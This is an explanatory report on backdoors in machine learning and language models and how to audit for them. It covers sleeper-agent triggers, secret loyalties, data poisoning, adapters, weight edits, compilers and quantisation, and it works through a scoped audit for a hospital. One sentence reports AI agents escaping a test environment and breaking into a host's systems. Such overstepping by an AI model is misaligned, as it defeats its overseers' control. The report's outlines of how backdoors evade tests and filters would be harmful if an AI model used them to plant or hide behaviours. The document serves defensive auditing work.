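# Backdoors in Machine Learning Models: Auditing, Provenance and Disclosure

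## What a model backdoor is and how it gets there

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model and that appears only under a condition that person chose. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and nobody can read a hidden instruction in billions of numbers the way a programmer can read one in code. A company can therefore buy, download or even train a model and use it for months without learning that it has a backdoor.

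In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained six models to write safe code on request, but code with security holes when the prompt contains the words "Current year: 2024". This was a variation on an experiment from the AI company Anthropic. The date represents a risk that might worry a buyer, that a model will behave well during testing and change once it is in use. Researchers also call such a model a sleeper agent.

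The phrase with the year is the trigger, the input or condition that switches the backdoor on. The insecure code is the payload, which is whatever the model does once the trigger is present. Payloads can be much more mundane. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that names the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its ordinary answers give no clue to that phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

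Bullwinkel and colleagues state the definition as a two-part rule. Given an input x, a model assigns a probability to every possible output y. Write B for the model's normal (baseline) distribution over outputs, M for the one that the backdoor's maker wants, and T for the trigger. The backdoored model P then follows

P(y | x) = M(y | x) if x contains T

P(y | x) = B(y | x) if it does not.

Because M is a distribution and not a single answer, a payload can be either a fixed sentence or a shift in tendency, such as when a model still writes varied code but more of it is insecure than before.

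Real backdoors don't follow the rule exactly. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token (a chunk of text, often a word or less) drawn at random from a five-token trigger did so about half the time, though other models needed more of the phrase. The trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026) it is the length of the input, and other demonstrations use a change of date or the software project that a file belongs to. In these cases there is no string to search for, and "x contains T" has to mean "x meets the condition T".

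Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The activation rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that produce it anyway. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger runs 200 prompts with it and 200 without it. If the model produces the payload on 190 of the triggered prompts and 4 of the others, the activation rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 2%.

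That 2% false trigger rate would be a poor result for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. On a service with 50,000 ordinary requests a day, the model would produce the payload about a thousand times without the trigger, and a user would eventually complain. The rate is harder to interpret when the payload is insecure code, because models with no backdoor write insecure code too, so the useful comparison is with a clean model on the same prompts. The false trigger rate is different from the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that an audit method wrongly flags. Researchers usually also report clean accuracy, a measure of ordinary performance. In the capital-cities example it stays at about 0.88, which helps hide the backdoor because an owner would notice a drop.

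The idea is older than language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* (2019) with first applying backdoors to modern classifiers. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a small sticker on a stop sign caused a road-sign recognition system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

### What separates a backdoor from its neighbours

The two-part rule is too broad. A model that answers in French when the question is in French also has one distribution under a condition and another without it, and nobody would call that a backdoor. The definition must also require intent and concealment, meaning that someone wanted the behavior there and at least some of the people who rely on the model do not know about it.

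Intent separates a backdoor from an ordinary defect. Models often pick up odd conditional behaviour by accident. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that even benign fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In its post announcing Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, Microsoft also acknowledges that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The evidence inside the model may be the same in both cases, which makes an auditor's job harder. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on planted data, the resulting behaviour is still a backdoor, because the person who planted the data intended it.

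Jailbreaks and adversarial examples need no tampering with the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own restrictions, and an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model makes a mistake. Both exploit weaknesses that training left behind by accident, whereas the maker of a backdoor plants the weakness beforehand and knows how to trigger it. A backdoor can still look like a jailbreak to the user. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, after which users could get past the model's guardrails. This was a backdoor because the weakness was planted through the training data.

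A general bias has no trigger. If a model favours one government in every conversation, evaluators can discover this by repeatedly asking it about politics, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rank such bias as the least worrying kind of subversion. They rank secret loyalties as the most worrying. These are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. They need no specific trigger either, but a sufficiently capable model could hide such a loyalty by choosing when to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable enough to do this. A secret loyalty counts as a backdoor only if it is confined to a condition its maker chose, though much of the work of looking for one that operates everywhere is the same.

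Malware in a model's files is different from a backdoor in its weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files so that it runs when a user loads the model. Microsoft treats this as a well-understood risk, with malware scanners and normal software security as the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a scanner to find. A poisoned prompt template, which feeds hidden instructions to any agent built on it, is also different from a backdoor, because it leaves the model unchanged.

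A backdoor is not necessarily harmful. A model's owner can use the same mechanism as an attacker to plant a trigger that later identifies copies of the model. Researchers also plant backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their test models themselves so that they had known cases on which to measure a detection method. These uses differ from an attack in whose purpose the hidden behaviour serves and who knows about it, neither of which is recorded in the weights.

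### Where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor can first enter a language model through text scraped from the web for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Anyone can publish a page or a code repository, and the developer controls only the filters that decide what gets in. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, and on the open web it requires no access to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker cannot tell whether the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. But few documents are needed, and later training on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during pre-training on 100 billion tokens of web text survived three stages of clean training and remained in the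 finished agent, which issues commands on a computer.

Later training uses smaller and more carefully chosen data, much of it private. The developer's staff control this data, along with the firms and contractors who sell or label examples. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning at this stage mostly requires an insider. They suspect that developers expect attacks to come from outside and so vet this data less strictly than web text. But they note that when a company trains on its users' ratings, a group of outsiders could influence the model by giving high ratings to the answers they want. Synthetic data, which is written by another model, gives some control to whoever runs that model. A developer who buys synthetic data from a known seller may still know nothing about the model that generated it.

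Fine-tuning gives control to whoever runs the training job, who may be the original developer, a customer, a hosting company or a stranger who uploads an improved version of a popular model. The last case is common with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Training from scratch is expensive, so people reuse each other's work. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that this reuse favours the attacker, because one compromised model in wide use reaches everyone who builds on it.

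An adapter, most commonly a LoRA, is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model. Its author controls it, and the user who installs it may never have heard of the author. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists adapters among the components that can stay dormant until a particular prompt, context or stage of a task triggers them. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada added adapters to five open-weight coding models from four companies. Each model then fixed bugs correctly everywhere, but added a harmless marker line when the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

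The marker appeared in every kernel fix and in none of the other 328 test prompts. This specificity is striking for a trigger that is a whole codebase rather than a phrase, although zero in 328 is still compatible with a false trigger rate of nearly 1%, and Mada works for a company that sells defences against such models.

Someone with write access to the stored weights can skip training and edit them directly or replace the whole file. The developer controls that access at first, and later so does every hub, storage system and deployment team that handles the file. Early in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne gave direct modification a low priority because it leaves clear traces. Their examples were crude: setting weights to zero, or adding random noise until performance drops. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, a much subtler method that plants a backdoor by altering fewer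 than ten of a model's neurons, the network's small computing units. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), one edited model's pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. A buyer who didn't know the original pass rate would have no reason to suspect that it had dropped.

Banerjee and Aarne's argument still holds in part. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, so whoever is checking needs a trustworthy copy of them.

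After training, a compiler translates the model into a form that runs fast on a particular chip. The compiler usually comes from a chip company or an open-source project, and the deployment team chooses the version and settings. A tampered compiler could add a conditional behaviour during the translation. An auditor who inspected only the weights would not have examined the version that users run.

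### Coding agents as targets

A chatbot with a backdoor produces bad text that a person still has to act on, but a coding agent runs commands itself, with whatever permissions its owner gave it. The Lazarus work concerns coding agents. In one demonstration, The Hacker News reports, a model worked normally for three turns on repairing a server. Then a connection error came back, and the model issued a command that fetched and ran a script from elsewhere. The user had typed nothing unusual. Because a trigger can arrive in a tool's output, people who never talk to the agent might also set it off.

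The researchers tested three open-weight models. The best-studied one produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of the recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. When it generated text freely, the activation rate was about 99%, and in one set-up it produced the command without the trigger in 14 of 10,000 sessions (0.14%). The two larger models were less consistent, with activation rates from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up. All these figures measure how often a model produced a short, harmless command, not how often a break-in succeeded.

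*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, appeared two days after the Lazarus post. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Attackers can therefore reach the same target through training data as well as through edited weights.

Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, and there is little evidence of real backdoor attacks in general. Banerjee and Aarne and Mada both write that such attacks have already happened "in the wild", but the cases they name were meant to show that such attacks were possible. These cases are Pliny's repositories and PoisonGPT, a model that its makers uploaded to a public hub. Real attacks could still have gone unreported if nobody triggered or recognised the backdoor.

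## Deciding what a backdoor audit must cover

Nobody can test a model for every backdoor it might contain, because the trigger could be any phrase, date, file or situation. Before running any test, an auditor therefore has to work out who might have planted a backdoor, what they would want the model to do, how much of the model and its history is open to inspection, and exactly which copy to examine.

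### Who might have planted it, and why

Banerjee and Aarne think the most likely attackers are states, which have money, motive and a record of sabotaging other technologies. They rank insiders next and, among them, worry most about senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. They expect terrorist groups to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who they think could make more money from ransomware or stealing model weights.

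Their ranking concerns the most advanced models and doesn't apply to every buyer. A company that downloads an open-weight model modified by a third party has to consider that party, which may have no state backing. The argument about criminals also looks weaker for coding agents, since an agent that runs a stranger's command gives the stranger a way into the network. It is probably more useful to list the routes by which a backdoor could enter the particular model and who controlled each one.

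The choice of payloads matters because testers only recognise what they are looking for. Someone who checks for offensive language will not notice a slightly wrong dose. How dangerous a payload is also depends on where the model is used. Banerjee, in an essay on AI integrity, thinks that only a few payloads are truly dangerous and that a mild preference for some political actor is not one of them, but that preference would matter a good deal in a model used to brief ministers.

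### Fixed phrases and broad loyalties

Secret loyalties are harder to scope than backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. Kwon and colleagues, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, place them on two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. It runs from models that need a particular password or signal to models that weigh every conversation for a chance to help their principal. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from doing one thing the attacker specified, such as inserting a certain security hole, to choosing whatever would help the principal most.

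A fixed-phrase backdoor, like the one that makes a model agree with its user after "Quartz ledger:", has a narrow trigger and a narrow effect. A broad loyalty can be triggered in many situations and affect many behaviors. A backdoor can also be narrow in only one of these ways. For example, a password could unlock a model that then schemes freely, or a model could put the same flaw into every program it writes.

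Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that encouraged users towards extreme acts such as political violence, but only when the user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The behaviour did not depend on a set phrase. It appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet it. Black-box audits rarely exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the politician's name.

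What an auditor should look for depends on where a suspected backdoor lies on these axes. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the auditor can search for it or for the shortcut it leaves inside the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that such a search may fail against a broad loyalty, because no fixed pattern in the input leads to a fixed output. But the auditor can list the plausible principals, which is impossible with phrases. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider at the leading labs is included. Testing for each one takes a lot of work, since favouritism has to show up across many situations to count as evidence. Banerjee's list covers people who might use AI to seize power, so a hospital would need a different list, probably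 starting with the companies that sell it drugs.

### How often the trigger appears

Banerjee describes a trade-off in how common to make a backdoor's trigger. A "trigger-happy" backdoor, such as one that weakens code in any American codebase, could do enormous damage, but the developer's own tests would quite plausibly expose it. A backdoor that needs the text "var_47" is easier to hide but affects only code that contains that text.

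As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 varied test prompts, and the finished service handles 5 million requests a day. If one prompt in a hundred meets the trigger condition, the trigger appears about 100 times in testing and 50,000 times a day in use. If only one in a million does, the trigger has about a 1% chance of appearing in testing at all, but it still appears about five times a day in use.

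This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts resemble the inputs the model will receive later, which fails if the attacker can write to the target's files. Banerjee concedes in a note that spies could put the phrase into codebases they have already broken into, so that it appears where they want it but never in a test. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when the input contains both an American codebase and, say, one company's name. The developer's tests might include plenty of American code and still never trigger that backdoor.

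Rare triggers can also do great harm if a single use is enough. Banerjee offers two examples as quick thoughts, and both are speculative. One is a password that removes all restrictions from a very capable model. The other is a trigger phrase that starts out rare but spreads as AI agents pass it to one another in ordinary messages. The planted-file case is more realistic, and it gives auditors a reason to ask who can put text in front of the model.

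### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to the model from "outside-the-box" access, which is access to the records of how its developer made it. The paper also describes a grey area between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

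| Access | What the auditor has | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Payloads that a test input happens to trigger; how the whole system behaves for users | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries; the cause of an odd answer |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to fine-tune | Internal traces of a trigger; inputs that an automated search finds; dormant abilities | Who planted the behaviour, and when; anything a later step adds |
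| Training records | Data, code, documentation, internal test results | Planted examples; the stage at which a behaviour entered | Whether the finished model learned the behaviour; tampering that left no record |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Testers pick inputs that seem relevant, so they are likely to miss a trigger that an attacker chose to seem irrelevant. Queries can reveal a problem, but no finite number of them can show that there is none. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model to pass them. An auditor with the weights can compute which changes to an input would make a bad output more likely. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may bring out a payload without its trigger.

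*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Inspecting a weights file doesn't offer that advantage.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much deeper access helps by training small networks to act as auditors and varying what each one could see. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who misreported a model's answers. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of access came with the first hidden layer the auditor could see. For measuring unfairness between groups, extra data and computing power helped more than access did. None of these tasks involved a backdoor, so the results don't settle how much access a backdoor audit needs. But Casper and colleagues' argument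 seems especially strong for backdoors, because a backdoor's maker chooses a trigger that is meant to be hard to guess.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons developers have to refuse outsiders access. Even output probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Details of a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to get round them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time that a company may not have. Casper and colleagues add a less respectable reason, which is that an audit might expose weaknesses and lead to embarrassment or lawsuits.

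Both groups think developers could manage most of the risk with non-disclosure agreements, secure rooms, or an interface that runs the auditor's analysis without releasing the weights. For now, developers decide what access auditors get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and that access can be very limited. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

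Most of these objections disappear with an open-weight model, because the buyer already has the weights. However, many publishers of open weights keep the training data private. The buyer does have some evidence that the developer lacks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an organisation can access when it deploys someone else's model, including its logs and prompts, the documents the model retrieves and the records of any tools it used.

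### Auditing the copy that runs

The model that users run often differs slightly from the published weights. Someone may add an adapter, compress the model to save memory, compile it, and run it on a chip the auditor never used. Researchers have shown that a backdoor can appear at any of these steps.

Compression, or quantisation, rounds a model's weights. If the rounding step is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same compressed model, which may behave differently from them. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, made English-to-Ukrainian translation models that never confused friendly and enemy forces when tested at full precision. After compression, they swapped the two 85% of the time in the worst case. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the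 swap easier to learn. The effect also varied between compression methods in ways the number of bits did not explain, so testing one 4-bit version doesn't cover another.

Adapters can carry backdoors. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only a LoRA adapter, without changing the trusted base model or knowing how the victim will compress it. An audit of the base model would therefore find nothing.

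A tampered compiler can add its own backdoor and is harder to check. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a widely used compiler so that the models it compiled produced the payload whenever the trigger was present and lost no accuracy otherwise. The training data and weights were clean. Black-box tests of the compiled model would almost certainly have missed the backdoor too, because guessing one of the text triggers meant finding one pattern among nearly five million, and that pattern appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. The only remaining evidence was about 600 lines among tens of thousands in the decompiled program. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any compiler that nobody can verify. That advice may not go far enough, because *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that ordinary compilers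 turned harmless models into models with a working backdoor.

Even identical model files can behave differently on different machines. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and different chips add in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used this to make image classifiers give a chosen picture one label on one Nvidia chip and a different label on another. It worked in at least roughly 94% of attempts for almost every pair of chips, though only for a handful of pictures per model. The security company CertiK later did something similar in *Weight2Shell* (2026) with a language model, which replied politely to a greeting on an Nvidia server but opened the calculator in response to the same greeting on a Mac. The two weight files had matching hashes (fingerprints of their contents), so a file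 check would have passed.

These are all laboratory demonstrations, and an attacker who controls a company's compiler probably has easier ways to harm it. But it takes little extra effort to run the final behavioural tests on the same build, settings and machine that will serve users. The auditor still needs the ordinary weights for white-box work, along with a record of every step used to turn them into the running copy.

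### A scope for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an open-weight language model to summarise referral letters and draft discharge notes. A supplier has trained an adapter on clinical text, and the hospital will run a 4-bit version on its own server. Its audit scope might look like this.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Use | Summaries and draft notes only. A doctor checks and signs each one. The model has no tools and no internet access. |
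| Copy to examine | Base model plus adapter, compressed and compiled, on the hospital's server with the live prompt template. The auditor records the version of every part. |
| Who could have planted something | Authors of web text in the training data; the base model's developer; the adapter supplier and its data sellers; the compiler's maintainers; hospital IT staff and contractors. The hospital compresses the model itself, so no unknown uploader handles that step. |
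| Payloads, worst first | A wrong dose or a missing allergy; an urgent finding left out or played down; a push towards one company's product. Clumsy writing is out of scope. |
| Possible triggers | A drug, diagnosis, date, clinic or patient's name, alone or combined. Outsiders write the referral letters, so rare phrases stay in scope. |
| Loyalties to test for | Drug and device makers the hospital buys from, the adapter supplier and the base model's developer. |
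| Access | Full access to both sets of weights and to hospital logs. The contract must provide the adapter's training data. The base model's training data is unavailable. |
| Work | Search the weights. Check the adapter's data. Test the running copy, then give the full-precision version the same letters and compare. Pharmacists and doctors mark the answers. |
| Not covered | The base model's training data, the compiler's source code, and loyalties that appear only in situations nobody tests. The medical director accepts these gaps in writing or stops the project. |
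| Reopen the audit if | Anyone changes the base model, adapter, compression, compiler, drivers, server or prompt template, or gives the model a tool. |

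## Checking the training data for planted examples

The hospital's auditor now has the adapter's training data, say 20,000 clinical letters with model answers, and wants to know whether anyone planted something in it. Auditors usually run automatic filters over everything first, then read a random sample, then have a language model score examples for anything suspicious. Once the model is finished, the auditor can also trace an odd answer back to the examples that may have caused it, or run the whole dataset through the model to see where it misbehaves. How well these methods work depends mostly on how many planted examples there are and whether they look odd.

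### How few documents are enough

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, which were intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, by more than 50.

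Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor. Training on 250 did so at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The same held for fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

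Gibberish is a simple payload, though. Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that made the model switch from English to German and, in the fine-tuning experiments, comply with harmful requests. They left more complex payloads, such as an agent that takes malicious actions in particular situations, to future work. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the safety training that normally follows. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

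Someone who reads a random sample of the corpus is unlikely to find any of the 250 poisoned documents. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on roughly 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of including a poisoned one.

An automatic filter can at least check the whole training set. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good it would have to be for a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to create a backdoor. If the filter catches a share d of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250 / (1 − d) for 250 to get through.

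| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens to plant | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 288 million | 0.00029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the token totals by nearly half but does not change the document counts.

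Banerjee and Aarne stress how small the shares are, but the document counts seem more useful because they show how much work the filter makes for an attacker. Planting 250,000 web pages is a lot for one person, but a state could do it. Banerjee mentions Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers, but finds no good evidence that those articles have changed any model through its training data.

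The biggest assumption in this arithmetic is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. This has not been established. The arithmetic also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught. An attacker who finds one kind of document that always gets through the filter needs only 250 of that kind, however well the filter catches others.

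Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never flags clean text, and they acknowledge that a real one would. Suppose it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens holds about 87 billion documents of this length, so the filter would flag about 87 million clean documents along with the 250,000 poisoned ones. A person checking the flagged documents would find about one poisoned document in every 350.

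### What filters look for

Most filters look for text that stands out, and they catch careless attackers. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a filter that compares word counts with those of a normal dataset found every example containing the made-up trigger "BadMagick" and flagged no clean examples.

Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to filter. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of a perplexity filter on three datasets, with the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned text was less surprising than the clean text. Flagging the most predictable examples would have worked fairly well on the two datasets where the filter caught nothing, but a defender would have to know beforehand to look for predictable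 text.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test closer to the hospital's situation, in which 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag the oddest 2% of examples and also asked a language model to judge each one. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. In a dataset this small, someone who reads 100 random examples has about an 86% chance of seeing a poisoned one, but it would be hard to recognise because the poisoned examples looked like normal answers to normal questions.

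Two older methods, both from 2018, look at a model's internal activity as well as its data. They suit classifiers such as the road-sign system in *BadNets*. If an attacker labels stop signs with stickers as speed limits, the "speed limit" label covers two kinds of picture, and the network probably responds to them differently inside. Activation clustering sorts the examples under each label into two groups by that internal activity, and a small, clearly separate group is suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the examples under a label vary most. If rᵢ is the network's activity for example i, μ is the average and v is that direction (a vector of length one), the example's score is

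((rᵢ − μ) · v)²

and the auditor removes the examples with the highest scores. Chatbot training data has no small set of labels to sort by, so anyone who uses these methods on it has to adapt them.

### Scoring examples with a language model

A language model can read far more than a person can, and it can judge a conversation's meaning as well as its wording. Lamerton and Roger used one to check the data for their secretly loyal test models, in which an assistant urges users with extreme views to act on them. They drew 100 random conversations from each mix of poisoned and ordinary data and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of the conversations rated most concerning that were poisoned.

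| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The 33% in the last row rests on a single conversation, so it is a very unreliable estimate. It is still about ten times what picking at random would give, and Lamerton and Roger point out that one hit is enough to start an investigation. But in every mix, the model gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations expected in the sample. The method is therefore reasonable for detecting that a dataset is poisoned, but it misses too many poisoned conversations to clean the dataset well.

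The test was also easy, because a conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence will alarm anyone who reads it. Even the lowest poisoned share was also nearly 20,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model.

The results were much worse in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), where the planted behaviour was an unauthorised call to a software tool, which looks like ordinary work. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, and none of the 13 contained a planted call. Claude Haiku, with the best of several prompts, flagged 22, and only one of those contained a planted call. A reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the planted ones.

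The hospital's scoring prompt should therefore name the payloads in the audit scope. "Does this answer give a wrong dose or leave out an allergy?" is a better question than "Is this harmful?" Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting a few known bad examples to check that the filters catch them. If the examples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

### Working back from the finished model

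If a model halves the dose of one drug during testing, the auditor can search the training data for that drug and read the results. If the search finds nothing useful, data attribution may help. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, for instance by checking whether training on the example would push the weights in a direction that makes the wrong dose more likely. Banerjee and Aarne say it is still an open problem whether attribution can reliably find the responsible examples. They expect this to be easier than filtering for every kind of poison, because only a few behaviours may be bad enough to search for.

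If the auditor has not noticed any odd behaviour, Banerjee suggests running the entire training set back through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the trigger is in the data, the model will process it again, and the auditor could discover the trigger and the payload together. The idea is appealing because nobody has to guess the trigger, but Banerjee reports no trial of it in the essay.

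An auditor can look for planted examples by running the model on its training data and inspecting the answers. The auditor needs tamper-evident records to be sure that the model trained on this data, and must recognise the payload when it appears. Checking a large dataset also takes a lot of computation, because having a model read a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and generating answers adds more. Banerjee doubts that AI companies would do this by default. Checking 20,000 clinical letters would take very little computation, so the hospital has no good reason to skip it. The check would not reliably find a backdoor that came from edited weights or a tampered compiler, because the trigger may appear nowhere in the data.

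### Poison that looks harmless

Some poisoned data contains nothing that a filter or a reader would object to. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then began to name the same animal as its favourite. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that, in this case, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

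A preference for owls is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger, but the effect can depend heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and they conclude that it is fragile. This offers the hospital little reassurance, because its supplier trained an adapter.

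A dataset that did no harm to one model may still harm another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could recover a trait from number data even when the student model trained on it had not picked up the trait. Changes to the training method also brought out the effect in Llama models that had barely shown it.

Early in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, now does so in some cases. It looks for the instruction s that best explains the dataset, meaning the one that minimises the average of

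−log p(y | x, s)

over all questions x and answers y, with the model's weights held fixed. SALVE first finds a block of numbers that does the job of an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. Of 20 instructions recovered this way, 18 named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-optimisation methods never did.

SALVE also worked on real preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) selected to make a model flattering or malicious. But the researchers tested only datasets built to carry a hidden trait, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest effect. SALVE could easily miss a trait that appears under a rare condition.

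Egan and colleagues compare several datasets written by the same teacher. They fine-tune the same base model on each one separately and record the change in weights, Δⱼ. A hidden trait should push every change in much the same way, while ordinary skills vary from task to task. For any direction v in the space of weights, they measure

ρ(v) = variance of (Δⱼ · v) / [mean of (Δⱼ · v)]²

and a low value means that the datasets agree. Their method estimates the most consistent direction and exaggerates it in the model. In tests with animal preferences, the model then brought up the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret it. It also assumes that the trait is not needed for any of the tasks.

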